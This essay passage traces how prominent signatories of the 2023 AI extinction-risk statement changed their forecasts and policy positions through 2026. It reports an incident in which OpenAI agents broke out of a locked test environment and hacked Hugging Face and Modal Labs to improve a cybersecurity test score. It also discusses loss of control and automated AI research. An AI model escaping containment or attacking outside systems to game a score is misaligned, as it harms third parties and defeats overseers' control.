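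Amodei's position is closer to Russell's than the words "prohibition" and "infeasible" suggest. Amodei wants legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without restraint. Many people expect superintelligence to arrive this way. Russell wanted developers to show that superintelligence was safe before they built it. The two disagree mostly about whether development should continue in the meantime.

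Policy positions are some evidence of what people believe when taking them is risky. An OpenAI researcher who signs a call to prohibit what OpenAI is trying to build risks more than one who asks the government to study ways of slowing down, and so probably feels more strongly. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a company head who declines to sign may doubt the danger, doubt the remedy or have a business to protect.

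### Altman and the call to lower the temperature

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Altman wrote afterwards that people "should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" in the debate over AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* argued that this was unconvincing because Altman had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

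His appeal was about tone, and it doesn't show that he had stopped believing in the danger. In the same post he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that society was going through perhaps its largest change ever. The appeal does complicate the accusation that company heads talk about doom because it sells. By that spring, at least one senior executive at OpenAI thought that optimism sold better. In a staff memo, its chief revenue officer criticised Anthropic for a story "built on fear" and promised that OpenAI's "positive message" would win.

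Three months later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause model training. He then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

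In May 2023 Altman and his co-founders warned of superintelligence, which they considered conceivable within ten years, and compared the risks of existing AI to those of other internet technologies. In July 2026 he was alarmed by models that OpenAI had already built. The harm he described then was less severe than extinction, since a society can harden itself against cyberattacks. His remedy was not new, because the 2023 essay had already proposed a limit on how fast AI could improve each year.

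### Amodei's view of the models of 2023

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

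This recollection is convenient for him, because it supports his choice not to slow down in 2023. But it is consistent with his Senate testimony that year, when he described existing models as mostly passive and linked his signature to long-term risks from autonomous AI. The testimony is good evidence that he signed for reasons other than a belief that the systems of 2023 could cause extinction.

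Amodei's forecasts changed a lot. In July 2023 he expected the first large-scale danger within two to three years, from people misusing AI for biology, and he gave no date for loss of control. Almost exactly three years later, OpenAI disclosed the break-out, which was a small case of loss of control. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be an enormous disaster but far short of extinction. He expected the scale of damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

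The AI system that Anthropic's CEO feared soonest was at first an assistant for bioterrorists, and later a swarm of agents. He had previously given no date for loss of control, but came to see it as imminent. By the end of November he had written an essay proposing laws to slow development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the essay also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

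In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when worries about AI peaked in 2023–2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He blamed sensationalist social media accounts and calls for extreme action without evidence, and he praised people who had studied the risks soberly for years, presumably including himself. The passage therefore doesn't seem to be a retreat from the statement, although CAIS published the statement during that peak.

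### Hinton and Bengio on automated research

Hinton's policy views changed more than his fears did. In 2023 he dismissed the six-month pause as completely unrealistic because AI would be too useful for anyone to stop. In 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The two positions may be compatible, since a prohibition on superintelligence would still allow the AI tools for medicine and solar cells that he had thought nobody would give up.

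Bengio's explanation in 2025 was very close to his 2023 one. He told the Future of Life Institute that scientists must learn to design AI that cannot harm people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use", which correspond to the accident and the deliberate order in his 2023 formula. He also said that AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". In October 2023 he had expected superhuman abilities to be possible "within the next few years". If "a few" means three, the 2023 forecast was for 2026 and the 2025 forecast was for 2028.

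In September 2026 both men joined more than 20 researchers in a paper on automated AI research. Two other signatories of the 2023 statement, Song and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, were co-authors. An institute's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, adds an estimate of the workforce to I. J. Good's old argument. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy an AI, an advantage Hinton and Bengio had both stressed in 2023. Copies of an AI researcher running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more people, and as they helped build better successors, years of progress might happen in months. Diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate would slow this feedback, though preliminary evidence suggested it could overcome them.

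According to Stan (2026), *The window for action may close* cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is five years after the statement, which fits the near end of the 5 to 20 years that both Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023. However, an AI that can finish such a project is not necessarily more intelligent than people at everything.

The outcome they described had not changed much either. The researchers wrote that in the extreme case loss of control could lead to humanity's "marginalisation or extinction". People would survive marginalisation, so even this extreme case did not necessarily mean that everyone would die. Hinton has elsewhere put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%.

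### Schneier

There is much less on record from Schneier since 2023. In 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and this surprised some long-time readers of his blog. He may have agreed with the book or only found it worth arguing with. He has not clearly retracted his June 2023 post, in which he denied that AI posed a risk of human extinction, so that post remains the best guide to his view. The endorsement gives no date and does not suggest that he had the book's kind of superintelligence in mind when he signed the statement.

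### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", perhaps by "the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

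The two men were talking about different periods. Coxon's "the end of the decade" is about four years after his post, while Hubinger's "the next decade" runs to 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well expect the danger to come early or late, but his figure is not an estimate of what Coxon claimed.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set Hubinger's estimate beside several others, but the numbers do not all measure the same thing. The article explained that "doom" was a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control.

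| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans die | Next ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Not specified |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not specified |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |

Paul Christiano, who signed the 2023 statement and joined OpenAI's board that week, also wrote that if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die". Although this fell short of predicting that everyone could die, the headline on Chivers's report called it a "human extinction warning". Schneier had made a similar complaint in 2023, when headlines about extinction surprised him, although the 2023 statement did use the word.

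Hubinger's phrase "all humans" makes clear that he meant extinction literally. It is evidence that at least one senior AI safety researcher at a leading company took literal extinction seriously in 2026, but it does not establish what Amodei or anyone else meant by "extinction" in 2023.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had offered no proof in his post, named no project that anyone could shut down and suggested no legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing secret about what either company did.

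Unlike Cristianini, who in 2023 wanted to know how AI would kill eight billion people, Coxon's critics mostly wanted evidence of misconduct and advice on what to do. Coxon was quite specific on the points that readers of the statement have argued about. He named the system ("self-improving superintelligence"), the date and the outcome in a few sentences.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that better-known people had said similar things several times since 2023, and that a very similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. He thought the timing explained the difference, since the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. Forlini thought the recent OpenAI break-out had also helped, because it gave people a concrete example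 of AI going rogue. Lichtenberg also described an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

### How the meaning of "AI" has moved

In May 2023, the AI that most people had tried was a chatbot that responded only when prompted. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that within four years the technology had gone from people's first experience of AI that understood language to "superhuman feats of software engineering" and breakthroughs in mathematics. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over the same four years, models went from barely being able to write code to writing most of the code at the leading companies.

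Stan reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That was quick even by the industry's standards. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-out that summer.

The statement's text has not changed, but readers now associate the word "AI" with these systems. Suppose somebody in 1905 had warned that "aircraft" might one day destroy cities. A reader in 1945 would have thought of bombers and been right about the danger, but the warning could not have been about the fragile aircraft of 1905. Similarly, someone who first reads the statement in late 2026 may picture agents that break into companies, and conclude that Hinton and Altman were warning about AI already in use when they signed.

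Some of what the signatories called future AI has since arrived, such as agents that act for long periods without supervision, but superintelligence has not. Their 2023 warning about future AI can therefore apply partly to the AI of 2026, even if they haven't changed their minds.

The date also matters for critics' statements. When Narayanan told the BBC that "current AI" was nowhere near capable enough for such risks, he meant the models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Quoting him today without the date makes his judgement appear to cover later systems that he had not seen.
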